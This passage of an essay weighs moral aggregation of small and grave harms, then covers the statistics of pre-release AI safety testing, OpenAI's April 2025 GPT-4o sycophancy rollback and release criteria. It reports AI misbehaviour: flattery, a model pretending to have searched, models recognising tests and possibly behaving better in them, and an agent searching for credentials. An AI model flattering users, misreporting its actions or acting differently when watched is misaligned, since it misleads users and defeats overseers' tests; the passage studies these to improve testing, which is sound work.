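- Preventing 50 broken ankles (150) beats saving six legs (120).
- Preventing one death beats preventing 50 broken ankles, because a strength of 3 is too low to count against 100.

These choices form a cycle. If all three options are available, the dying person's claim rules out saving the ankles, and we save the legs. If we then become unable to save the dying person, we should switch to saving the ankles, even though we were never going to save that person. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve's attempt to deal with such cycles fails.

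Tomlin argues that the principle also violates other plausible requirements of consistency. In the earlier choice between six legs and 50 ankles, the ankles win. Suppose we add one dying person to each group. Legs still count against a death but ankles do not, so the group with the legs now wins by 220 to 100, even though we added the same claim to both sides.

A defender could cancel the two deaths before comparing the rest, which restores the original answer. But if one of the two claims had a strength of 99 instead of 100, the claims would no longer cancel, and the answer would flip again. In *The relevance view*, Mann still thinks the approach is worth defending, partly because it fits widely shared judgments about both headaches and more serious harms. Anyone who shares those judgments will find it hard to avoid a circular ranking, since Norcross's chain of injuries creates the same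 difficulty.

### Deaths that nobody can trace

The claim that a small shift causes grave harms is easier to accept, because it compares deaths with deaths, but people still resist it. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, the philosopher Stephen John recalls an epidemiologist who had just given a talk praising Rose's population strategy. That strategy gives police a reason to fine drivers for minor speeding, but afterward he complained that they had fined his friend for driving slightly over 80 when they could have been chasing reckless young drivers.

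John doesn't attribute such reactions to simple irrationality. He thinks we have good reasons both to help the people at greatest risk and to improve health overall, and that no policy can always do both. The prevention paradox illustrates this conflict, and Thompson (2016) asks whether governments should adopt population-wide measures when the typical person can't expect to benefit.

Part of the resistance comes from the difference between identified victims, whom we can name, and statistical victims, whom we expect but can't name. Norcross grants that people give more to save a child they have seen on television than to save thousands they haven't, but he denies that being able to name a victim matters morally. He imagines that almost everyone in New York has died in an accident, and argues that it would be no better for the governor to kill the unknown survivors with a bomb than to find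 them, write down their names and shoot them.

He then considers a death that nobody could trace even in principle. A president decides to spare one of two condemned prisoners and leaves the choice to a truly random computer. The vice president unplugs the computer, and both prisoners die. There is no fact about which prisoner would have lived, yet the vice president has done something as bad as killing one person. By the same reasoning, a measure that shifts a population's risk can be responsible for deaths even if no investigation could ever link it to particular victims.

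### Before or after we know who is harmed

Contractualists compare the complaints of individuals, which makes statistical deaths awkward for them. If a policy gives each of a million people a tiny risk of death, we could consider the complaint each person has beforehand, which is tiny (the *ex ante* view), or the complaint of whoever dies, which is enormous (the *ex post* view).

Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with an example that Rüger (2018) discusses in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one leg permanently paralyzed. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 will die.

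On the ex post view, a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralyzed leg, so the doctors should choose the safe vaccine, which paralyzes one leg of every child. On the ex ante view, they should compare each child's prospects under the two vaccines. If a healthy life is worth 10, a life with one paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child and the safe one has a value of 8. Anyone who cared only about one particular child would choose the risky vaccine, and Frick argues that the same choice is right for a million children. The doctors could tell every family that they had done what was best for their child on the evidence available.

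The vaccine example is a strong argument against a simple ex post view. Fried (2015) extends it in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, arguing that contractualist principles either are aggregation under another name or would forbid all action once they covered ordinary risks, because almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. A supporter of the ex post view can reply that we should discount the worst-off person's complaint by the chance that nobody will be harmed. That would help with an isolated small risk, but not with a million children at risk, because at least one will almost certainly die.

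Rüger objects to the ex ante view with a case about 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25 boxes, where flying glass will disfigure everyone slightly but permanently. If disfigurement reduces the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, contractualists should clearly protect the person behind the ordinary glass. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, each hostage's life has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the one box and 9.52 if he shoots at the 25. So on the ex ante view, we should let one person die to spare 25 others a fairly minor injury, merely because we can't see who that person is.

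If fewer than 20 people were in the stronger boxes, the same calculation would favor protecting the person behind the ordinary glass. Rüger objects that the number of people with minor injuries then decides whether someone dies, which is what contractualists had hoped to avoid. Frick replies that this counts the numbers without aggregating, because they matter only by changing each person's own chances. His reply is consistent, but it gives great moral weight to whether a box is transparent.

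Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, tries to avoid that result by asking whether the victim's fate is already settled. In one of Michael Otsuka's examples, the government can divert a disaster so that a man in Florida loses his leg, or so that a dust cloud passes over 40 million Californians and kills exactly one, who has an unknown genetic susceptibility. Steuwer would protect the Californian, because a particular person is already certain to die if the dust is released. In another, a giant roulette wheel selects the Californian by pure chance. No particular person is doomed beforehand, so Steuwer thinks the government may spin the wheel. Otsuka would protect the Californian in both cases.

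The ex ante view also favors identified victims. Suppose a mine's owners can either rescue Jones, a miner who will otherwise die, or make the mine safer for 100 others, reducing each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because no other miner's complaint about a 2-percentage-point difference in risk is nearly as strong as his. But with 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and Frick concedes that his view then goes too far in favoring Jones. He would supplement it with a principle that counts the total loss of life. Rüger objects that a defender of the ex post view could use the same principle whenever it was convenient.

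John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly finds that the ex ante view fits our intuitions in many cases like Rose's, but that it may be impossible to make it fit all of them. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why the eventual victims of useful but risky practices deserve compensation, since beforehand they had no more to complain about than anybody else.

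### One choice under five theories

An invented choice shows where these theories part. Ann will die without an expensive treatment and would lose 10,000 days of healthy life. A health service could spend the same money on any one of these programs instead:

- sparing a million people a headache, each as bad as losing 0.03 of a day, for a total of 30,000 days
- saving 20 people from losing a leg, each as bad as losing 2,000 days, for a total of 40,000 days
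- protecting a million people, two of whom have a hidden condition that would otherwise kill them, for a total of 20,000 days. No test can identify the two.

Each column of the table compares one program with treating Ann. For limited aggregation, a claim counts if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim.

| Theory | Headaches or Ann | Legs or Ann | Two hidden deaths or Ann |
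|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Headaches | Legs | The two |
| Strongest single claim, ex post | Ann | Ann | The two |
| Strongest single claim, ex ante | Ann | Ann | Ann |
| Limited aggregation, ex post | Ann | Legs | The two |
| Limited aggregation, ex ante | Ann | Legs | Ann |

Only full aggregation favors the headaches. The two hidden deaths outweigh Ann's on every theory that considers what will happen to the people who die. The ex ante views favor Ann because each of the million people has only a 2-in-a-million chance of being saved, worth 0.02 of a day. That is less than the 0.03 of a day each would gain from avoiding a headache, so without Ann, both ex ante views would favor curing the headaches and letting two people die. Few people would accept that once they knew about the hidden condition. Steuwer's version avoids this result because the condition has already settled who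 will die.

Frick would presumably also change his answer if the program saved enough people, as he did when there were 1,000 miners. So the case for preventing untraceable deaths depends on evidence that the deaths happen, not on accepting that headaches can outweigh a life.

Whether many medium-sized harms can together outweigh a grave one depends on the cutoff used in limited aggregation. The patients in the earlier example who wrongly put off seeing a doctor each lost ten days of health, a thousandth of the loss from a death. If a harm must be at least a tenth as large as a death to count against it, their losses would count for nothing against even one death, whether 5,000 or 5 million patients were affected. With the cutoff at a thousandth, the losses of 5,000 patients would together outweigh four deaths. Voorhoeve's test depends on whether we could sympathize with someone who wanted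 to avoid ten days of illness even if a stranger died as a result, and most of us probably could not.

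## What it costs to detect each kind of failure

A developer can weigh only the harms it knows about. Before a release, it learns about them mainly by running the new version on many test conversations and having another model grade the replies. A few thousand replies may be enough to reveal a shift in behavior, but a failure that happens once in ten million replies will probably be missing from a sample of a million.

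### How many replies a shift takes

Suppose a developer scores n replies from the old version and n from the new one, then compares the averages. The averages will differ by chance even if nothing has changed. The typical size of this chance difference, called the standard error, is √(2/n) standard deviations of the scores.

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, so they ignore differences smaller than 1.96 standard errors. They also usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. This chance is the test's power, and getting it to 80% requires a true shift 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. The smallest shift d that the test reliably detects is therefore 2.8 standard errors:

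d = 2.8 × √(2/n), or n = 15.7 / d².

A shift of 0.1 SD takes about 1,570 replies per version, and a shift of 0.02 SD takes 39,200. For a yes-or-no outcome that rises from a rate of p₁ to p₂, the formula becomes

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Telling a 10% rate from a 10.5% rate takes about 57,700 replies per version. Detecting the fictional update that made an assistant agree with 31 worried users in 100 instead of 30 would take about 33,200 per version. If it costs 2 cents to generate and grade a reply, this second test would cost about $1,300 for both versions.

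Test design can change these numbers a good deal. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends asking both versions the same questions and comparing their scores question by question. This removes the variation that arises because some questions draw flattery from almost any model. If the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the developer needs only half as many questions as when each version gets a different set. The correlation may well be higher for two versions of one model, which would reduce the number further.

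A test needs more questions when the questions are related. Miller found that, on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the true standard error was about three times what the simple formula gives. A developer would need about nine times as many questions to get the precision that formula implies. Asking the same question repeatedly helps only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, a second answer to each question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

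Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how small a change in behavior a small test can detect. He trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked them 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether they would seek more resources or access than a task required. When a model almost always gave the right answer, the test could detect a change of about 3 percentage points. When answers varied more, the smallest detectable change was about 6.5 to 11 points. Detecting changes half as large would take four times as many questions. Scoring the answers with a better judge would hardly have helped, because the judge contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise.

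A test can also miss a large change because of a single setting. One of Kaplan's models could reason before answering. After training on advice that was three quarters harmful, its accuracy fell 1.2 percentage points with reasoning on, too small a change to detect, and 30.4 points with reasoning off. Companies sometimes turn reasoning off to save money. A developer that had tested only with reasoning on would have learned far more by repeating the 30 questions with it off than by asking hundreds of new ones.

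Checking many dispositions also requires more replies. A developer that checks 20 dispositions at the 5% level should expect one false alarm even if nothing has changed. Using a stricter threshold for each prevents this but nearly doubles the number of replies needed. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, reports that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in one public ranking were not statistically significant after such a correction.

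Measuring an update's effect on users costs far more than measuring its effect on replies. If an update moves users' risk by 0.01 SD, a trial needs 157,000 people in each group to detect it. Following both groups for several months at $50 a person would cost $15.7 million. No feasible trial could detect an update that adds one death per million users a year, because with an ordinary death rate of 7 per 1,000, it would need about 109 billion people in each group. A developer can therefore find out cheaply that a disposition has changed, but it may have to estimate the worst consequences from other evidence.

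### The rule of three

With a rare severe failure, the developer usually sees no cases and wants to know how common the failure could still be. If it happens in a fraction p of replies, the chance that n independent replies are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the highest rate still compatible with a clean test is

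p = 3 / n.

*Missing data as data* credits this rule of three to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Under this rule, ruling out a failure rate of one in ten million takes 30 million replies with no failures. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that works at any confidence level, and at 99% the 3 becomes 4.6.

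The next table shows what the same number of replies can do for each kind of failure, again at 2 cents a reply.

| Replies per version | Cost per version | Smallest shift detected | Failure rate ruled out if none occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20 | 0.13 SD | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | $200 | 0.04 SD | 1 in 3,300 |
| 100,000 | $2,000 | 0.013 SD | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1 million | $20,000 | 0.004 SD | 1 in 330,000 |
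| 30 million | $600,000 | 0.0007 SD | 1 in 10 million |

Testing a million replies can detect a shift far smaller than most developers would worry about. But even if none of them contains a severe failure, such a failure could still happen 90,000 times a week among 30 billion messages. With 30 million clean replies, it could still happen 3,000 times a week. Ruling out an average of one a week would take 90 billion clean replies, or three weeks of ChatGPT's traffic. Failures by agents cost more to test for. If a simulated hospital task with access to files costs $4, 30 million of them cost $120 million.

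A model also has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. If its true failure rate were one in 20 million, half the limit, a test of 30 million replies would find at least one failure 78% of the time. To have an 80% chance of a clean test, the model would need a failure rate of about one in 134 million. But a clean test gives the same upper limit whether the model fails once in 100 million replies or can't fail at all. Drug safety researchers have a similar problem, since the rule can make a side effect that nobody has observed look more common than it is.

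### Why rare failures need a better judge

So far we have assumed that the judge makes no mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to allow for them. Suppose the judge flags a fraction t of real failures and a fraction f of good replies. If the true failure rate is a, the judge flags a fraction f + (t − f) × a of all replies. People label a small set of replies to estimate t and f. The developer then checks whether the share flagged in a much larger set is low enough, with a margin for the uncertainty in both estimates. This method limits the chance of certifying an unsafe model to a level chosen in advance, such as 5%.

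This works well when failures are fairly common. If the failure rate is 10% and the judge wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000, the correction is small. If the failure rate is one in ten million, the same judge will wrongly flag about 30,000 of 30 million replies, while only about three are real failures. Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't help, because even with 10,000 good replies labeled by people, the uncertainty in the judge's false-alarm rate would be over 3,000 times as large as the failure rate. Someone has to read every flagged reply, which takes 2,500 hours at five minutes each.

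Comparing two versions is more forgiving. As Kaplan points out, a judge's biases cancel out if they are the same for both versions.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Researchers can learn about rare failures from fewer replies. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query gets a dangerous answer. This chance might be as low as one in 10,000.

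To forecast rare failures, researchers measure the probability that each of a few hundred queries produces the failure, and keep the ten highest values. They convert each probability p to a score of −ln(−ln p) and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries with higher scores. The ten points usually lie close to a straight line, and extending the line gives a forecast for queries too rare to appear in the test.

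The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk, meaning the highest elicitation probability, among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Fitting a log-normal distribution to all the test queries, instead of only the worst ten, underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time.

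In the second result, the fit that relied on typical queries usually made the model look safer than it was, so average behavior can mislead anyone trying to estimate severe failures. This doesn't contradict Rose, because Jones and colleagues compared different queries to the same model, and their data can't show what happens to the worst queries when an update moves the average.

The forecasts extended to at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas going from 1,000 queries to 30 billion weekly messages means extending the line by a factor of 30 million. A line through ten points also depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, but people trying to get around a model's safeguards change their approach when one fails. Most experiments measured only the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because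 finding every dangerous answer meant sampling each query at least 100 times.

Besides the worst query, many low-risk queries can together pose a danger. A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer will produce at least one such answer 63% of the time.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a way to estimate, from fewer samples, how often a query gets a harmful reply. They make an unsafe copy of the model by altering its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful replies. The copy fails often, so a small sample contains plenty of failures. They then use importance sampling, which weights each harmful reply by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the copy would.

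Suppose the copy writes 1,000 replies, 50 of them harmful, and each harmful reply was 500 times less likely to come from the original model. Each harmful reply then counts as 1/500 of a failure, so the 50 together count as a tenth of a failure. Dividing that by 1,000 replies gives an estimated failure rate of one in 10,000 for the original model. Measuring that rate directly would take tens of thousands of replies.

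Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against direct samples of 10,000 replies per query and got similar answers with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, and it helped most where failures were rarest. Developers could therefore use it to measure extreme cases of ordinary dispositions as well as failures involving weapons.

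Testing only one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. In 10,000 direct samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Wording also made a large difference. One request about spreading xenophobia had about a one in 8 million chance of getting a harmful answer from this model, but a rewording with the same meaning had a 28% chance. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to the thousands of ways users might phrase the request.

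Only someone with access to a model's weights can make the unsafe copy, which rules out most outside testers. The copy must also fail in the same ways as the original, because a kind of failure that it almost never produces will usually be missing from the estimate. Direct samples of 10,000 can't confirm rates as low as one in 8 million. The tests covered small models answering single messages without reasoning first, not the long conversations in which some of the worst failures develop. The sycophancy test used only 20 queries.

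### Replaying real conversations

Both methods depend on having the right queries, and a developer can get realistic ones from its own users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a user message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. A judge then counts 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the company uses the counts to forecast how common each kind will be after release.

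The researchers compared such forecasts with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When a rate of disallowed content changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Simulation helped less when little had changed. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous version.

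Some forecasts were badly wrong. In the worst case, the model used the web browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had searched for something, 21 times as often as predicted. Another forecast was that GPT-5.4 would encourage unhealthy emotional reliance in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, down from 12.6 with the previous version. The actual rate was 32.1, so a developer relying on the forecast would have expected a small improvement when the problem had more than doubled. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

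Even without such errors, detecting a change in uncommon behavior takes a large sample. Detecting a 50% increase from 12.6 per 100,000 takes about 620,000 replies per version, by the formula for yes-or-no outcomes. The researchers estimated that 700,000 conversations would reliably reveal unanticipated kinds of misbehavior only if they occur at least once in 35,000. They acknowledge that simulating a million conversations is unlikely to catch a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. Such a failure has about a 10% chance of appearing even once.

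Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and other services. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate those systems' responses, using the original session, a copy of the code, and records of similar requests. When GPT-5.4 had to pick out the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, so it was effectively guessing. The sessions were all coding work by OpenAI's own staff, and a realistic simulation of a hospital records system would need its own data.

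Outsiders can make rougher forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

### Failures that users don't report

A developer could save money on testing by releasing an update and waiting for complaints. People who prioritize severe failures rely partly on users to notice and report small faults.

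Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, cast doubt on this. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 WildChat conversations and found 62,557 that had gone wrong. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In 12% the failure was visible, such as when the user complained or corrected the assistant, and 9% were mixed. Many of the invisible failures were confident wrong answers that the user accepted, or plausible replies to a question the user hadn't meant to ask. Software developers were the most likely to show that something had gone wrong, presumably because code that doesn't run is hard to overlook.

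The 79% figure needs some care because in 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so never had a chance to object. Among longer conversations, invisible failures made up 50%. When the researchers gave 2,000 of the single messages to newer models, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were invisible, but no user was there to object to the new replies. The researchers also counted any missed goal as a failure, so most of these cases were probably minor.

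If users give any sign of only 21% of failures, a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 10.5% raises the complaint rate from 2.1% to about 2.2%. Detecting that takes about 300,000 conversations instead of 57,700, and ChatGPT's users probably have that many within an hour. Bias is a more serious problem. People tend to like flattering replies, so an update that makes an assistant more flattering may cause more bad decisions but fewer complaints. A company that watched only complaints would think the update was an improvement. To avoid this, it has to grade a random sample of conversations, including those that seem to have gone well.

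### Models that recognize a test

Every estimate made before release assumes that a model treats test conversations like real ones. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete records of its own work and classify each as a test or a real conversation. It identified 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. Replayed conversations looked almost as natural as real ones.

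If a model recognizes tests and behaves better in them, both kinds of failure could become much harder to detect, and the developer couldn't tell from the results that this had happened. Suppose an update makes a model 0.1 SD more flattering, but it behaves as before in the 90% of tests that it recognizes. The developer will measure a shift of only 0.01 SD and need 157,000 replies per version to detect it, instead of 1,570. Or suppose a model never commits a certain severe failure when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99% of them. Then 30 million replies without that failure provide only as much evidence as 300,000 replies to tests it doesn't recognize, so they rule out rates above one in 100,000 instead of one in 10 million.

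These assumptions are pessimistic, because a model that can recognize a test may still behave normally in it. In Kaplan's experiment, the questions that looked most like tests revealed as much change as the others. He also cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same when they said they were being tested. But he concedes that he can't rule out that recognizing a test affects behavior, and calls this the blind spot of any test based on behavior.

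Replaying real conversations helps detect small behavioral shifts more than severe failures. Ordinary conversations show how readily a model agrees with people, but few give it an opportunity to break into a computer system. Testers usually have to invent that opportunity, and a model can more easily distinguish an invented situation from real use.

### Dividing a budget

A test averts harm only if the problem exists, the test detects it and the developer then fixes it. The value of the test is the product of those three probabilities and the harm that the fix prevents. Let A(x) be the expected harm averted by spending x dollars on tests for shifts, and R(y) the expected harm averted by spending y dollars on tests for rare failures. If the next dollar spent on shifts would avert more harm than the last dollar spent on rare failures, the developer should move a dollar across. It should keep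 doing so until the next dollar averts the same expected harm on either side:

A′(x) = R′(y).

The rule is about where to spend the next dollar, so the larger risk doesn't automatically deserve the larger share of the budget. It also assumes that each dollar does a little less good than the one before, which isn't true of very small tests. With 1,000 replies per version, a test raises an alarm 7% of the time when there is a shift of 0.02 SD and 5% of the time when nothing has changed, so it's better to fund one adequate test than two that are too small. Replayed conversations help detect both small shifts and severe failures, so their cost shouldn't be assigned to only one of them.

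To apply the rule, suppose a developer has $1 million to test for the two fictional failures described at the beginning, and fixes whatever it finds. The first is an assistant that reassures people about their symptoms too readily, and the second is one that overwrites allergy warnings. Suppose every $100,000 spent on testing for the first finds half of its remaining harm. Most of that money pays people to write realistic conversations and check the judge's work. Suppose the second failure happens about once in 144,000 tasks. Then 100,000 simulated tasks, at $4 each, have an even chance of revealing it, and each further $400,000 halves the chance of missing it.

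Under the first set of assumptions, one in 100 of the wrongly reassured users delays a visit that mattered, and together these users lose 50,000 days of healthy life a year. Hospitals run about 1,450 of the risky tasks a year, so the expected loss from the pharmacy failure is 5,000 days. Under the second set, only one in 1,000 of the users delays such a visit, but hospitals run about 15,000 of the tasks. The loss from delayed visits is then 5,000 days a year, and the expected loss from the pharmacy failure is about 50,000.

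| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from the shift, days a year | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected harm from the pharmacy failure, days a year | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Spent on tests for shifts | $626,000 | $94,000 |
| Spent on tests for rare failures | $374,000 | $906,000 |
| Days averted by the next $1,000 on either side | 4.5 | 18 |
| Total days averted | 51,700 | 42,000 |

A developer that chose the first split when the second set was true would avert only 28,800 days, and one that made the opposite mistake would avert 27,900.

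If both sets seem equally likely, the best split is $360,000 for shifts and $640,000 for rare failures. Rare failures get more money, even though both kinds have the same expected harm, because tests for shifts are cheap and soon find most of them. This split averts 49,200 days under the first set and 38,100 under the second, so it does fairly well either way.

The developer would do better still if it knew which set was true, because it could then pick the right split. On average, it would do as well with about $760,000 as it does with the full $1 million while unsure. It should therefore be willing to pay up to about $240,000 for a study that settled how many reassured users delay a visit and how many risky tasks hospitals run, even though the study would test no replies.

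## What should block a release

Tests protect users only if a bad result can stop a release. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about a new version of GPT-4o. The company released it anyway because it scored well on tests and the users who tried it liked it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), updates typically began as many small adjustments, which staff tested separately and then combined into one model. The adjustments in the April update included fresher data, changes to memory, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

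Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Even a modest change in weighting could make training encourage flattery. Suppose the main signal subtracts one point for a flattering reply, while users' clicks add three. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the clicks have 20%, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.2 points, so training discourages it. At 70% and 30%, flattery raises the total by 0.2 points, so training encourages it.

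The new version did more than flatter people. OpenAI says that it also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Before the release, OpenAI staff ran the new version on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. They also gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about subjects such as suicide and health. It measured made-up facts and deception mainly to track its overall progress.

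Experienced staff also talked to each new model to check for problems, and some said that this one "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged, although people at the company had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good numbers. It released the model and later said that this was the wrong decision.

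It could have checked the testers' impressions cheaply. Comparing about 6,300 replies from each version usually detects a shift of 0.05 SD. At 2 cents each, the replies would cost about $250, and someone would also have to write the questions. The April shift was large enough for users to notice in ordinary conversations, so a few hundred replies would probably have been enough to detect it.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and did not proactively announce it. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The new weights were therefore in general use for about four days.

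OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It said it would do so even if the evidence was indirect or came only from testers' judgment, and even if A/B tests looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

### What can stop a release in 2026

Companies report many of their safety tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is the system card for the models that ChatGPT started using on August 6, 2026. It compares them with the model they replaced, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. One test simulates long conversations with difficult users. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which Plus and Pro subscribers use, the share of acceptable messages in conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI acknowledged that this was a statistically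 significant regression and released the model.

OpenAI's reason was that it had seen no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two results differed. The simulations use hard cases, so their failure rates are much higher than those in ordinary use. But the card gives no numbers for the online result, and an online test can easily miss a problem this rare. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 500 in every million messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If bad replies to those 500 messages tripled from two to six, the company couldn't distinguish the increase from chance.

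OpenAI is stricter about severe risks, which led it to hold back its largest planned training run in August. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model of Astra's class must pass before staff can use it widely. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, sets out protections for research, internal use and public release. Under this system, it trains models offline and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

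The two system cards show what happened after some bad results.

| Measure | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capability in biology, chemistry or hacking | OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before release |
| Alignment tests for Astra-class models | Can stop wider use by staff |
| Replies about self-harm | OpenAI reported a significant fall for GPT-5.6 Sol and released it |
| Quality of health answers | OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol fell 3.8 points on one test and released it |
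| How much a model's written reasoning reveals about misbehavior | OpenAI reported a substantial fall for Astra and released it |
| Sycophancy | No separate score among the safety, health or alignment results |

OpenAI's 2025 promise may still have an effect that outsiders can't see. System cards cover only released models, so a version that failed a private sycophancy test would not appear in one. But neither card gives a minimum score on self-harm or emotional reliance that the model had to reach before OpenAI would release it.

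Anthropic tracks sycophancy from one generation of its models to the next. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi finds a lot in Anthropic's system cards that OpenAI's lack. More reporting helps outsiders, but a company can use a score to block a release only if it has set a minimum acceptable score. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. That category concerns models powerful enough that someone could use them to change people's beliefs and behavior on a severe scale, so it would not normally cover an assistant that had become slightly more agreeable.

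### A margin for the average

The first criterion a developer could adopt is a non-inferiority margin, which is the most a new version can worsen on a measure and still pass. The developer sets the margin before testing, then estimates how much worse the new version is and passes it only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below the margin.

OpenAI uses a weaker rule, calling two versions "comparable" when their scores show no statistically significant difference. A smaller test makes this rule easier to pass. The August model's score for handling requests about extremism fell from 0.943 to 0.906, so failures rose from 5.7% to 9.4%, and OpenAI counted the two versions as comparable. All the published extremism scores are consistent with a set of 53 prompts. If the set was that small, the fall amounts to two more failed prompts, but the test couldn't rule out a worsening of up to 14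 percentage points (treating the two scores as independent). A developer with a 5-point margin would have had to run a larger test before releasing the model.

The right margin depends on the harm. If sycophancy scores are normally distributed, a worsening of 0.05 SD adds about 18% to the number of replies more than three standard deviations above the mean. A margin of 0.05 SD may be tolerable for praise of poems, but it is too loose for medical advice. The fictional update that made an assistant agree with 31 worried users in 100 instead of 30 could pass under that margin, because the shift is only about 0.03 SD. For conversations about symptoms, a developer might choose a margin of 0.02 SD and run the larger test this requires.

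A developer needs ordinary conversations to measure average behavior, but most of the scores in OpenAI's system cards come from deliberately hard ones. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI also estimated rates of disallowed content in a sample that resembled real traffic. It could score the same kind of sample for sycophancy.

Each important disposition needs its own margin, because an overall improvement can hide a decline in one of them. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, but Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. Test questions should also be new to the model. OpenAI wrote several of its alignment tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have trained on them.

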